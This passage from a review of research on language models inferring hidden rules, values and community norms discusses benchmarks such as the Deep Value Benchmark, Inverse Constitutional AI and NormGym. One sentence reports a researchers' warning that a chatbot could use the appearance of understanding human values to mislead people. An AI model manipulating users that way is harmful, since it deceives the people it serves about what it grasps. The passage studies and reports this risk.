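| The same, but a person picks out a correct stated rule | 33% |
| Write and test programs from rules that people wrote | 45% |

Putting the rule into words added only two points, even when a person had written the rule, so GPT-4 had trouble carrying out rules by hand as well as finding them. Most of the improvement came from running code and checking the results. On a set of puzzles about lists of numbers, the full method raised accuracy from 31% to 69%.

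The remaining failures often occurred because the model never proposed the right rule. For 51 of the 100 puzzles, none of the 64 proposals was right, so testing them could not have found the answer. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) gives a more favorable assessment of the proposals, and reports strong results on several kinds of hidden rule when a separate program filters them.

In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, a program that fitted all of a puzzle's examples almost always gave the right answer on the test grid. The puzzle designers had chosen the examples to make that likely, but nobody chose the moderator's twelve posts that way. "Remove posts with shop links" and "remove posts by sellers" both fit all twelve, so testing would rule out many less plausible rules but couldn't decide between these two, which is the choice she cares about.

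### Weighing the rules that survive

Choosing between rules that fit the examples requires a prior, which Ellis (2023) supplies in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*. A language model reads the examples and proposes rules in words, another step translates each rule into code, and the system weights the rules using Bayes' rule. Its prediction for a new case is the total weight of the rules that include it.

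Ellis tested this on the number game, with numbers from 1 to 100. The likelihood follows the size principle, with an allowance for stray examples. If a rule covers n numbers, then the chance of seeing any particular one of them is

P(number | rule) = (1 − ε)/n + ε/100

and the chance of seeing a number outside the rule is ε/100. The quantity ε is how often an example is just a random number.

Suppose the examples are 25, 4, 36 and 81, ε is 5%, and the language model has proposed the four rules below. The priors are invented for illustration. They add up to less than 100% because most of the prior probability belongs to rules the model didn't propose.

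| Rule | Numbers covered | Prior | Posterior after 25 | Posterior after all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number from 1 to 100 | 100 | 10% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Square numbers | 10 | 1% | 48% | 96% |
| Numbers ending in 1, 4, 5 or 6 | 40 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.04% |
| Only 4, 25, 36 and 81 | 4 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 4% |

Each example has a probability of 0.95/10 + 0.05/100 = 0.0955 under "square numbers" and 0.01 under "any number". Four examples therefore favor "square numbers" by a factor of 9.55⁴, or about 8,300, which far outweighs its ten times smaller prior. The last rule fits the examples even better, but its tiny prior gives it a lower posterior than "square numbers". The probability that 49 belongs is the sum of the posteriors of the two rules that include it, which is 96%. Only "any number" includes 50, so the probability that 50 belongs is 0.1%.

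If a fifth example were 50, a learner that deleted failed rules would have to reject the squares rule. With the 5% allowance, that rule keeps a posterior of 94%, and the 50 looks like a stray example.

Ellis fitted the prior to people's judgements about which numbers belonged, so the system could learn what kinds of rule people find natural without anyone stating one. With 50 to 100 proposals per problem, its predictions came very close to the average ratings of eight people. On the "wudsy" objects, it accounted for 81% of the variation in people's answers. It was also more accurate than GPT-4 alone and within three points of human accuracy. Ellis limits the claim to abstract concepts such as "prime numbers less than 30", not ones that depend on perception, such as "dog".

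*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) tests a successor that keeps a small pool of rules and revises it as examples arrive. The test used 250 hidden procedures for changing lists. With five proposals at a time, the successor's predictions of which procedures people find hard were more accurate than those of an older system that searched up to 500,000 programs per example. The order of examples can also mislead it, as it can people. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and keep that rule when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If the 31 comes near the end, they tend to settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. This can happen because a learner with only a few rules in mind may drop one before the evidence for it arrives.

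Considering several possible rules at once helps a system choose what to ask, which is a practical advantage over a single chain of reasoning. Piriyakulkij and colleagues built a shopping assistant that picks the question expected to reveal the most about which product the customer wants, and it did better than plain prompting. They used a language model to judge whether an answer fits a product such as a bottle of shampoo, because that is hard to check in Python. A language model would also have to judge whether a forum author is selling something. On the forum, a system considering both rules could ask the moderator about a link from someone with nothing to sell.

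### Models trained to reason

In most of the older experiments, the models prompted to reason had little training in doing so. Zheng and colleagues included a small test of three early reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% on three datasets, while DeepSeek-V3 got 26.5% by answering immediately, at about a thirteenth of the cost. The other two, QwQ-32B and o1-mini, did worse than every model that answered immediately.

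That deficit has largely disappeared for rules with a definite answer. Current models, which reason at length, have nearly solved ARC-AGI-2. Reasoning also helped in the hidden-category games and the protein experiment described earlier.

Reasoning can still hurt newer models on easier tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) compares the same models with reasoning on and off, on short text tasks such as finding the longest string. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% with reasoning off and 81.9% with it on. Reasoning made no difference for Gemma4-31B. The paper attributes the loss partly to reasoning that disrupts the format of answers the model would otherwise have got right. Some of the benchmark's prompts contain no examples, so it isn't mainly a test of inferring rules. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which covers mostly small models, likewise finds that reasoning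 training helps on tasks that need extended reasoning but not on pattern matching. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) links long deliberation to failure on questions about what other people believe, which are closer to a moderator's work than the tasks in *SyntaxBench*.

These results leave open whether current models still lose accuracy on hidden grammars or on categories with exceptions. Success on grid puzzles is weak evidence either way, because every grid puzzle has a rule that someone could state.

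### What can be put into words

Reasoning step by step should help most when a standard has a few parts that have names. If the moderator cares about links, sellers and whether a post answers a question, a model that considers all three in writing for each post is less likely to overlook one.

Reasoning can help even when a judgement has many parts. In another task that Liu and colleagues took from psychology, the model had to choose the best of four apartments, each with 80 described features. People do badly at this when they deliberate, probably because they can't hold so much in mind. With reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 81% to 95% when the best apartment was well ahead, and from 50% to 62% when it was only slightly ahead. GPT-4o gained only in the easier case. Every feature had a description and a rough value, so the models could add them up, even though the task looks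 like one of overall judgement.

Reasoning is riskier when the relevant features are hard to describe. All six models that Liu and colleagues tested got worse at picking out a face from similar ones when they reasoned first. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64% to 51%. Similarly, a forum moderator might remove posts because they "don't sound like us". A model that has to give a reason for those removals might settle on exclamation marks, and then remove a regular's excited post about a new bike. Chain-of-thought prompting also made models less likely to generalise by value on the *Deep Value Benchmark*, so the risk may not be limited to style.

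The number game also shows signs of a leaning towards rules that can be stated. Bazigaran and Sohn estimated how much weight people and o1-mini gave to mathematical rules rather than nearness, on a scale from 0 to 1. People scored 0.9 and o1-mini scored 1, so o1-mini showed no tendency to include a number merely because it was close to the examples. We can't attribute this to its reasoning, because the models without reasoning training generalised even less well.

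Judging by resemblance can also reproduce biases that a moderator may not want to keep. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the grammar result and finds that the same shift away from association can reduce some social biases. Suppose the moderator has been harder on posts in clumsy English without noticing. A model that has to give reasons may be less likely to pick this up from her labels than one that answers immediately. She might prefer the model that gives reasons, even though it would then predict her decisions less accurately.

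## Experiments with moral values and personal preferences

If a moderator is harder on clumsy English without noticing, her labels reflect both her standard and her taste, and don't show which is which. Ashkinaze and colleagues built the *Deep Value Benchmark* to test which of the two a model learns when a person's values and tastes have always led to the same choice. In their example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, even when that means a longer wait. These doctors all happen to practise family medicine, so an assistant might end up recommending only family doctors.

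Ashkinaze and colleagues call the two kinds of feature deep values and shallow preferences. Drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, they define a deep value as something a person, on reflection, wants to want, such as being just, and a shallow preference as something a person happens to want, such as one colour of sweet over another.

### A trial from the Deep Value Benchmark

In one trial, an invented user chooses between AI assistants for legal work. The model reads several of this user's past choices, each with a short description of the two assistants, and then predicts a new choice.

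| | One assistant | The other assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Every past choice | Prevents harm, sends frequent updates (the user's pick) | Corrects past errors, sends few updates |
| Test question | Prevents harm, sends few updates | Corrects past errors, sends frequent updates |

The test question swaps the pairing, and Ashkinaze and colleagues score a model by how often it goes with the value.

The researchers took the values from two existing lists. Six are duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross, including keeping promises and making up for past wrongs. Five come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, including tradition, security and universalism. For the shallow preferences, GPT-4o proposed pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal address, and crowdworkers rated them. The researchers kept 20 pairs that the raters considered shallow, balanced in appeal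 and widely applicable.

The researchers sampled 400 combinations of values, preferences and eight settings, such as healthcare and finance, because there were far too many to test them all. For each combination, each prompt contained 5, 20 or 40 past choices followed by one of ten test questions, for a total of 12,000 prompts. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta produced more than 100,000 usable answers.

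People also checked the descriptions, which a language model had written. Twenty participants learned which value a user preferred and predicted the user's choice between two assistants. In 91% of 200 trials, they picked the assistant meant to express that value. Another 21 participants learned which value and shallow preference went together, and they correctly picked the assistant that matched both in 98% of 210 trials.

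The 91% is more informative because those participants had only the value to go on. Someone in the other group could have found the right assistant by looking for frequent updates and ignoring harm. The models had to work out a preference from past choices and then predict a choice in which value and taste conflicted. Neither group of participants did this, so we don't know how often people would follow the value on this test.

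### How often the models followed the value

Across all nine models, the answer followed the value rather than the shallow preference in 30% of trials, and every model was below 50%. Ashkinaze and colleagues then repeated the test on a sample of 1,302 prompts with two changes of wording. In one, they asked the model to think step by step and give a 50-word rationale. In the other, they told it to go by the user's underlying values if these conflicted with shallow preferences.

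| Model | Original wording | With a rationale | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
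| All nine | 30% | 25% | 33% |

Adding examples made almost no difference. The models followed the value 31% of the time with five examples and 30% of the time with 20 or 40. Larger models didn't do better either. In three of five comparisons between two models from the same family, the smaller one followed the value more often.

Writing a rationale made the models follow the value less often. The rationales frequently mentioned the shallow feature, which fits the evidence that reasoning in words gives more weight to whatever is easiest to name.

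How often models followed a value depended more on the value itself than on the setting or the number of examples. When the user's choices expressed tradition, models followed it 51% of the time, compared with 42% for universalism. They followed keeping promises and self-improvement least often. To look for a reason, Ashkinaze and colleagues had each model rate every value from 1 to 10 for how common it is and how distinct it is from other values. The odds of following a value fell by about 14% for each extra point for commonness and rose by about 25% for each extra point for distinctiveness.

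This exploratory analysis of eleven values can only suggest an explanation. The models' own preference for tradition is unlikely to be the reason, since the benchmark *Value Portrait* found that 44 language models emphasize tradition less than values such as benevolence and security. Perhaps a user who keeps choosing the traditional option stands out more than one who keeps choosing the helpful option.

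### What the 30% measures

The earlier calculation showed that an ideal learner's score would also stay flat from 5 confounded examples to 40, so the 30% measures the models' prior rather than a failure to learn.

The exception was a learner that assumes people are more careful about their values than about their tastes. Its scores would have risen with the number of examples. The models' scores did not, so they seem not to have made this assumption. But nobody told them to make it, and it may not be true of people choosing software.

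The score is also an average over many questions. A model could follow the value in 30% of trials because it is unsure on every question, or because it confidently follows the value on some questions and the shallow preference on the rest. The gap between tradition and the other values suggests that the mix of questions explains at least part of the score.

The lean towards shallow preferences isn't obviously a mistake, because that depends on how real people choose. Both legal assistants serve a good purpose, and a busy lawyer might care less about whether the software prevents errors or corrects them than about how often it interrupts. Ashkinaze and colleagues grant that deep values don't always guide choices, and that it isn't always reasonable for a model to predict the choice that fits the value. They suggest that differences between models, or changes over time, may be more useful than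 the raw score. They also describe perfect confounding as a worst case, since values and tastes overlap only partly in ordinary life.

The descriptions may have made the shallow preferences easier to see. The instructions for writing them prohibited naming the value but not the preference. In the legal example, every description mentions updates or feedback in some form, while preventing harm appears as avoiding pitfalls, risks or mistakes. The test question also makes the values harder to tell apart. The assistant meant to correct past errors looks for "potential communication errors" and resolves them, which sounds a lot like preventing harm. A careful reader could choose that assistant because it seems to prevent harm.

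The researchers' best reply to the objection that neither answer is wrong is the instruction to follow underlying values. With that instruction, the person giving it wants one particular answer, and the models still gave that answer only 33% of the time. This counts against the models, but the instruction doesn't name the value or explain what makes a preference shallow. A model could reasonably take a liking for frequent updates as a sign that the user values openness.

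People don't always agree about that boundary either. Crowdworkers who were given definitions of both terms sorted the full set of candidates correctly 70% of the time, excluding neutral ratings. Their accuracy was 91% when the shallow candidates were limited to the 20 that the researchers kept. The models also had to answer the instructed question immediately. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not combine the instruction with a rationale, so we can't tell whether a model would have done better if it had first tried to work out the user's values.

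Models can recognise the values when someone names them, scoring 95% and 99% on the two checks that people had taken. A short forum post, *do llms learn our preferences or just our behaviors*, concludes from this that the models "can represent values fine" but don't learn to express them in this setup. Ashkinaze and colleagues similarly suggest that the models struggle to infer which value lies behind a set of choices. That may be right, but the checks were also easier because they never set the user's value against a known taste, so a model had no reason to pick the other option.

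The researchers could add to the benchmark one or two past choices in which the user picks the assistant that prevents harm and sends few updates. This would help to show whether models score low because they have a strong prior or because they can't infer values. In the earlier calculation, one such choice moved a learner from 30% to 79%. If models responded in roughly that way, their low scores would reflect only their prior. If they kept following the updates, that would be much better evidence that they can't learn a value from choices.

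All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. There seems to be no published replication on models from 2026, although the data are public. Better reasoning could help a model follow the instruction about underlying values, where the original models did poorly, but it can't extract an answer that the examples don't contain. The rapid progress on grid puzzles therefore doesn't tell us what a replication would find.

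### Turning a person's choices into written principles

If a model could write down the principles behind someone's choices, the person could read the list and object to anything that looked like a coincidence. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, developed a method for doing this. The name refers to constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write a list of principles (a constitution) and a model uses it to judge answers. Findeis and colleagues go the other way, from judgements to principles. Their data consist of pairs of chatbot answers, with a record of which answer a person preferred. The method has five steps:

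1. A language model looks at one pair at a time and proposes principles that would explain the person's choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups principles that have nearly the same meaning.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair. The principle can favour either answer or be irrelevant.
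5. Software drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices, or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top few.

The ranking favours broad principles. A principle that gets 30 choices right and 10 wrong scores 20, so it ranks above one that gets 12 right and none wrong. The 10% threshold also removes rare exceptions. If the bicycle moderator allows shop links only from a repair charity that seldom posts, her exception will never reach the list.

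To test a list, the researchers give it to a language model and count how often the model's judgements match the person's.

| Choices to reproduce | Without a list | With a list |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs | 38% | 87% |
| Ordinary human preferences | 73% | 68% |
| The same preferences, reversed | 27% | 66% |

The arbitrary tastes came from three rules the researchers had made up, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same 30 pairs it had derived the list from. The other two rows are a stricter test because GPT-4o derived principles from 65 pairs and then judged 65 new ones.

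With ordinary preferences, GPT-4o did slightly worse using the list than relying on its own idea of a good answer. A few written principles evidently leave out some of what the model already knew about what people like. With reversed preferences, the list helped a lot, so it must have contained information about the choices. But reversing GPT-4o's usual verdicts would have scored 72%, six points better than the list.

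Findeis and colleagues also wrote personal constitutions for two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. This is close to the moderator's situation, because one user had made twelve judgements and the other nine. Agreement rose from 83% to 93% for one user and from 89% to 94% for the other when the model was given three principles derived from that user's judgements. These gains are small, about one extra judgement out of twelve and half a judgement out of nine, averaged over six runs, and the model was tested on the same judgements the principles came from. One user's principles didn't help with the other user's choices, so the principles did reflect something individual. It is unknown whether they would predict either user's next choice.

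Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) ran a larger follow-up, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, using new pairs throughout. They applied the method to three collections of human preferences with six models, including GPT-5.4-mini. On average, a model with a list of principles matched 64.5% of the choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then had models test each principle early on and rewrite the mediocre ones using cases where those principles had failed. This made the principles clearer and more widely applicable, but raised the overall score by only one point.

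Many of the original principles were little more than descriptions of single cases. In one run, half of the principles applied to about two or fewer of the 520 training pairs. Where the principles applied, they were right an average of 88% of the time on training pairs and 59% of the time on new pairs. GPT-4 similarly strung together descriptions of the "wudsy" objects it had seen.

### Why different lists do equally well

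Clifford and colleagues compared two lists of principles that DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini derived from the same conversations. They chose this pair because the scores on new choices were nearly identical, at 65.7% and 66.0%. DeepSeek's list favoured answers that show understanding of the user's concern and pay attention to relationships. GPT-4o-mini's favoured answers that invite the user to say more, and included a principle about practical advice on managing cash flow. The two lists would give readers quite different ideas of what these people wanted.

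Confounding is part of the explanation. Longer answers usually contain more examples, steps and detail, so a principle favouring any one of these will support many of the same choices. Findeis and colleagues call this the Rashomon effect, a statistical term for very different models fitting the same data equally well. They stress that a principle can match someone's choices without having helped to cause them.

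The modest scores also leave room for the lists to differ. Two lists that are each right in about two-thirds of cases could be wrong in entirely different cases, and would then disagree in about two-thirds of all cases.

The score also depends on the model that applies the list. Suppose a list for the bicycle forum contains "remove advertising" and "keep posts that answer a question", and a shop owner answers a question by linking to their own shop. The two principles conflict, so whoever applies the list has to choose between them. To measure how much this matters, Clifford and colleagues applied the same principles in two ways, by giving the whole list to a language model and by counting each principle as one vote. The two methods reached the same verdict only 73% of the time, or 78% with the improved principles.

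Models also interpret individual principles differently. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72% of the time. A model agreed with itself on a second run about 80% of the time, so not all of the disagreement between models was noise. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a score describes a list together with the model that applies it. A moderator who approves a list should therefore also check verdicts from the model that will use it. If she later switches models, the policy may change even though its wording stays the same.

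### Asking questions instead of collecting labels

A model can ask a person questions instead of relying on the examples they already have. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) compared labelled examples with questions that the model asks. They gave each of 388 people five minutes to convey a preference to GPT-4. The subject was which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like.

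Some participants described their preferences in writing. Others answered GPT-4's open-ended questions, answered its yes-or-no questions, or judged cases it had made up. For the articles, two more groups labelled existing news stories, which the researchers had picked at random or for variety. Afterwards, the participants judged new cases, and GPT-4 estimated how likely each was to say yes. The score reflected how much probability GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answer, and how quickly this improved over the five minutes.

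For the articles, GPT-4's questions led to significantly better predictions than either kind of labelling, and open-ended questions did especially well. If someone says they don't enjoy articles about health and wellness, the model can apply that to hundreds of articles, whereas from a single rejected article about yoga and mental health it can't determine whether they dislike yoga, health advice or that particular headline. The advantage was smaller and less certain on a measure that ignored how confident the predictions were.

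The evidence on morality is weaker. Li and colleagues had no existing set of bread-theft scenarios for people to label, so the comparison with ordinary labelling covers only the articles. GPT-4's yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than people's own descriptions in all three subjects, but each method had only about 30 people, so the difference for moral judgements could have been due to chance.

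The transcripts show how an answer can distinguish between motives that a label would not. GPT-4 asked one participant about stealing from a large corporation to feed a family when no work was available. The participant probably wouldn't object to that, but added, without being asked about revenge, that stealing a loaf to get back at the corporation would be a problem. The label "acceptable" alone would not have shown whether the corporation's size or the family's hunger mattered to the participant.

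But people's statements about their own preferences are not fully reliable. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with people's written descriptions than with no information, though this could be noise. The moderator might similarly tell a model that she removes all shop links, then keep the longtime member's post when she sees it. An assistant that asked her about particular posts as well as general policy might notice the contradiction.

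Li and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4 playing invented characters, such as someone who follows Immanuel Kant's ethics. The methods that worked best with these characters also tended to work best with people when the subject was articles or email addresses, but not when it was moral judgements. This is a reason for caution about moral experiments with simulated people, including the invented users of the *Deep Value Benchmark*.

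### Values that a person has not stated

The invented users have only the values the researchers assigned to them, so when the test question separates harm from updates, there is no fact about which assistant the lawyer would choose. In this respect the benchmark resembles the experiments with made-up rules, even though it uses moral terms. It can show which answer a model tends to give, and whether newer models tend to answer differently, but not whether a model's guess about a real person would be right.

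Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, studied real people who had not set out to describe their values. Twenty participants chatted with an AI companion for a month, averaging about 159 exchanges each. An AI system then used the chats to predict how each person would answer a standard 57-question values questionnaire. Its predictions matched the participants' answers moderately well. It tended to overestimate how much people valued independence of thought and action and to underestimate how much they valued tradition.

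Models followed tradition more often than any other value in the *Deep Value Benchmark*, where users expressed it in every choice they made. In casual conversation, people may not mention customs they take for granted, so a model that relies on what they say will miss them, which may explain the underestimate. Participants complained that the system relied too heavily on what they had happened to talk about and that it fell back on stereotypes.

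At the end, 13 of the 20 participants said they were convinced that AI can understand human values. This is better evidence of the system's persuasiveness than of its accuracy, and Yun and colleagues warn that a chatbot could use the appearance of understanding to mislead people. The questionnaire is also an imperfect standard. It records what people say about their values, so it too may miss values they hold without recognising them.

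A better test would combine these designs. Researchers would find a person whose past choices fit two explanations, then ask both the person and the model about a new case where those explanations predict different choices. Li and colleagues had real people and new cases, but they didn't arrange the cases to separate particular motives. Ashkinaze and colleagues arranged their cases carefully but had no real person to ask. On the bicycle forum, the moderator's twelve decisions fit two explanations, and the longtime member's link would separate them. The moderator could judge it in a few seconds.

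The moderator's verdict would still show only what she chooses. The benchmark defines a deep value as something a person would endorse on reflection, and no set of choices can establish that. If she has been removing posts in clumsy English, a test that separates clumsy English from everything else will confirm that she does so, but it won't reveal that she would be embarrassed to learn of it.

Written principles could be useful here even when they predict poorly, because people can read them and remove the ones they don't endorse. Findeis and colleagues tested a principle favouring the answer that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It matched 57% of the choices in a large sample from Chatbot Arena, although few of the people choosing would have listed it among their values. If the moderator's list included "remove posts with poor grammar", she could cross it out.

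## Experiments in which a community's reactions reveal the rule

New members of the bicycle forum usually can't ask the moderator what her standard is. They see which posts she leaves up and which she removes, and she may eventually remove one of theirs. Social scientists call this kind of unwritten rule a norm. A norm is a community's shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, which its members uphold with sanctions. A sanction is any visible response to a violation, from a fine to a cold silence.

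In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave the model a set of labelled cases. A newcomer to a community has to learn without one, by noticing that a reaction is a sanction and working out which behaviour provoked it, while doing whatever they came to do. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 put language models in this position. The law scholar Gillian Hadfield co-wrote both and calls the ability they test normative competence.

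### Why researchers make up silly norms

A model could follow a familiar norm, such as waiting its turn in a queue, without learning anything from the community. Both studies therefore use arbitrary norms. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls norms of this kind "silly rules", meaning that they have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. Everyday examples include dress codes and greeting rituals.

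Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules are indirectly useful because they show people whether their group still enforces its rules. People seldom see whether their neighbours would enforce a rule against violence, but they can see every day that a dress code is enforced. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) describes simulations in which groups with silly rules that imposed little burden kept more of their members when something reduced confidence that the important rules would be enforced.

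An AI system that joins a human community will therefore probably encounter many rules that it can't deduce from what is good for people. But models may do better with real norms than with silly ones, because a rule against advertising, for example, has a purpose that a model can infer.

### NormGym

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated café drawn on a grid. The model controls a newcomer with two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Simple planning software controls the other five to nine characters. A hidden norm applies to everyone. Any character can break it, but a red cross then appears on the offender for one step, in full view, and the offender loses 20 points. Reaching a goal earns 10 points.

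The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step, the model receives a picture and a list of positions, chooses whether to move or wait, and writes its best guess at the norm. The researchers tell it that a norm may apply and that red crosses mark violations. One of the other characters is always ignorant of the norm, so the newcomer has a chance to see sanctions against others as well as against itself.

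To test the model, Li and colleagues fix its last guess and start new episodes, three in the café and three in another building, such as a bank or a library. In each episode, the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm, so the model can't comply by luck. It passes only if it reaches both goals without a single violation, which the researchers call joint success, so it can't pass by standing still either. There are 50 norms in four families, and the table gives the three strongest models' rates of joint success in the café.

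| What the norm governs | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where characters may go (12 norms) | Nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% |
| How and when they move (11) | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0.0% |
| How they queue (16) | The queue goes one step left, then straight back | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% |
| How they share space (11) | Only one character at a time in a marked zone | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% |
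| All 50 norms | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% |

The hardest family of norms differed between models. Claude Opus 5 did well with queues and badly with shared space, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the reverse. Each model had one chance to learn each norm, so these differences rest on 11 to 16 attempts and could be partly luck. In the unfamiliar buildings, Claude Opus 5 fell only to 51.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol to 40.7%, so what they had learned depended little on the layout of one room. Four small open-weight models almost never succeeded anywhere.

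Most failures came from not knowing the norm. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success rose from 44.0% to 90.7%. The three models had little trouble finding their way, reaching between 86% and 96% of their goals.

People achieved 88%, but this figure counts only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, so Li and colleagues had about four attempts at each norm to choose from. If everyone had a 50% chance of success, the best of four attempts would succeed about 94% of the time. The figure shows that people can solve the problems, which is what the researchers wanted to check, but not that an ordinary person would beat Claude Opus 5.

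### Learning from sanctions and learning from compliance

The written guesses show what the models learned from. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate every guess against the true norm. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps, then levelled off well short of the truth, even though the newcomers kept breaking norms and receiving red crosses. The guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after someone else's, and barely after the newcomer watched other characters comply.

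In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that characters must not move within six squares of someone from a different group. Between steps 40 and 96, other characters made 173 such moves, none of which drew a red cross. The model kept its belief until one of its own moves drew a penalty. Every violation in this world brings a sanction, so a single unpunished move refuted the belief. A cautious model might have assumed that a few violations escaped notice, but 173 were too many to explain that way.

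The experiment's design may have contributed to the asymmetry. In the prompts that Li and colleagues print, the model's memory lists where everyone stood during the last ten steps, but it records sanctions only for the newcomer, including up to five older ones. A cross on anyone else appears in the picture for a single step, and the model keeps no record of it unless it mentions the cross in its notes. A model with a full log of everyone's sanctions might learn more from them. The limited record explains less about the 173 moves, because at every step the picture showed characters who had just moved and had no cross.

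A learner can in principle infer much about a community's norms just by watching people comply with them. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built a learner that watches others gather apples beside a river that slowly fills with dirt. The learner isn't a language model. It has a list of 68 possible norms, and it knows that the others want apples for little effort. When someone walks past ripe apples on another's land, that behaviour is unlikely if the person simply wants apples, and much more likely if a norm forbids taking them. The learner applies Bayes' rule to each observation like this.

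Nobody in this experiment punished anyone, but when the experienced characters followed five norms, the learner had acquired 83% of them after 300 steps. According to Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, methods that learn habits from sanctions by trial and error take millions of steps.

However, only 32% of the norms it adopted were in force, or roughly four real norms alongside nine imaginary ones. For example, it concluded that nobody may move when more than 55% of the river is dirty. The others never did so because someone always cleaned the river before it got that bad. It also tended to miss a real norm that obliged farmers to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmers had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, which the learner took as a sign that no such duty existed.

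A newcomer who reads the bicycle forum for a month and sees no shop links faces the same difficulty, because there may be a ban or nobody may have had a shop to recommend. They would learn more from seeing one link removed than from a month without links. Compliance is common, but it looks the same as habit or circumstance, and sanctions help to distinguish them. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) used this in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. They gave simulated agents a component that learns from everyone's sanctions which behaviour the group disapproves of. The agents also had a motive to punish whatever the group punishes, and norms emerged among them.

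Sanctions can also teach the wrong lesson. Li and colleagues trained a simpler program by trial and error on each norm separately, for a million steps. In the café, it always reached its goals when there were no penalties. When it lost points for violations and collisions, it reached only about a tenth of its goals and spent more than half of its time waiting. It had apparently learned that moving was likely to be penalized.

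The researchers also tried to teach a small language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the missing ability. They fine-tuned it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. In one version, the model picked the hidden norm from a list. In others, it chose a permissible move, judged whether another character's move broke the norm, or did both.

The model got much better at the exercises. On norms it had not trained on, its accuracy at judging other characters' moves rose from 53%, close to guessing, to 80%. But when it had to enter the café and learn a new norm for itself, joint success rose only from 0% to 13.7% (seven of 51 episodes, three for each of 17 norms), even after the combined training, which worked best. Watching others still had almost no effect on its guesses. These results suggest that judging a single move is a different skill from gathering evidence over 200 steps. The model is tiny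 by current standards, however, so they are weak evidence of what the same training would do for a large one.

### Reading the Room

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) uses conversation instead of movement. Three language models discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. Two form an established community with a hidden norm, such as including a tick symbol, opening with the invented word "gramblix", or writing "drendal" in place of "and". The third, the small model Gemma 3 4B, is a newcomer that answers much better when it can read the others' reasoning. If its message follows the norm, the others share their answers with it. Otherwise it receives only "No response."

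This sanction is much less informative than a red cross on a particular move, because it covers the whole message and doesn't indicate what was wrong with it. Many online communities also remove or ignore posts without explanation. On the first of 50 questions, the newcomer mainly watches the others talk among themselves, and it gradually takes part more on later questions. Wynn and colleagues tested 48 norms.

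In the simplest condition, the only help the newcomer had was a record of its last ten discussions in its prompt. The newcomer almost never followed the norm, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Using a version of Claude Sonnet as the newcomer did not help. Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory alone is not enough for learning norms.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the prompt they print never mentions a norm. It encourages the newcomer to debate and, if the others won't engage, to find constructive ways to restart the conversation. A model that gets no reply might reasonably try to be friendlier or argue better. The failure shows that these models did not suspect a hidden condition, which matters in practice, but it does not show that they couldn't have found it. In *NormGym*, by contrast, the researchers told the newcomer to look for a norm.

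The researchers then built four versions of what they call a normative module, which rewrites the newcomer's message before the others see it. Direct Edit gives a language model several transcripts of the community's discussions and has it edit the new message to match their patterns. Infer + Edit has the model state the norm in a sentence or two, then edit the message to fit. The Contrastive module compares the community's messages with the newcomer's messages that got no reply. The Theory of Mind module keeps a record of what each member seems to believe about the norm and how strongly they enforce it.

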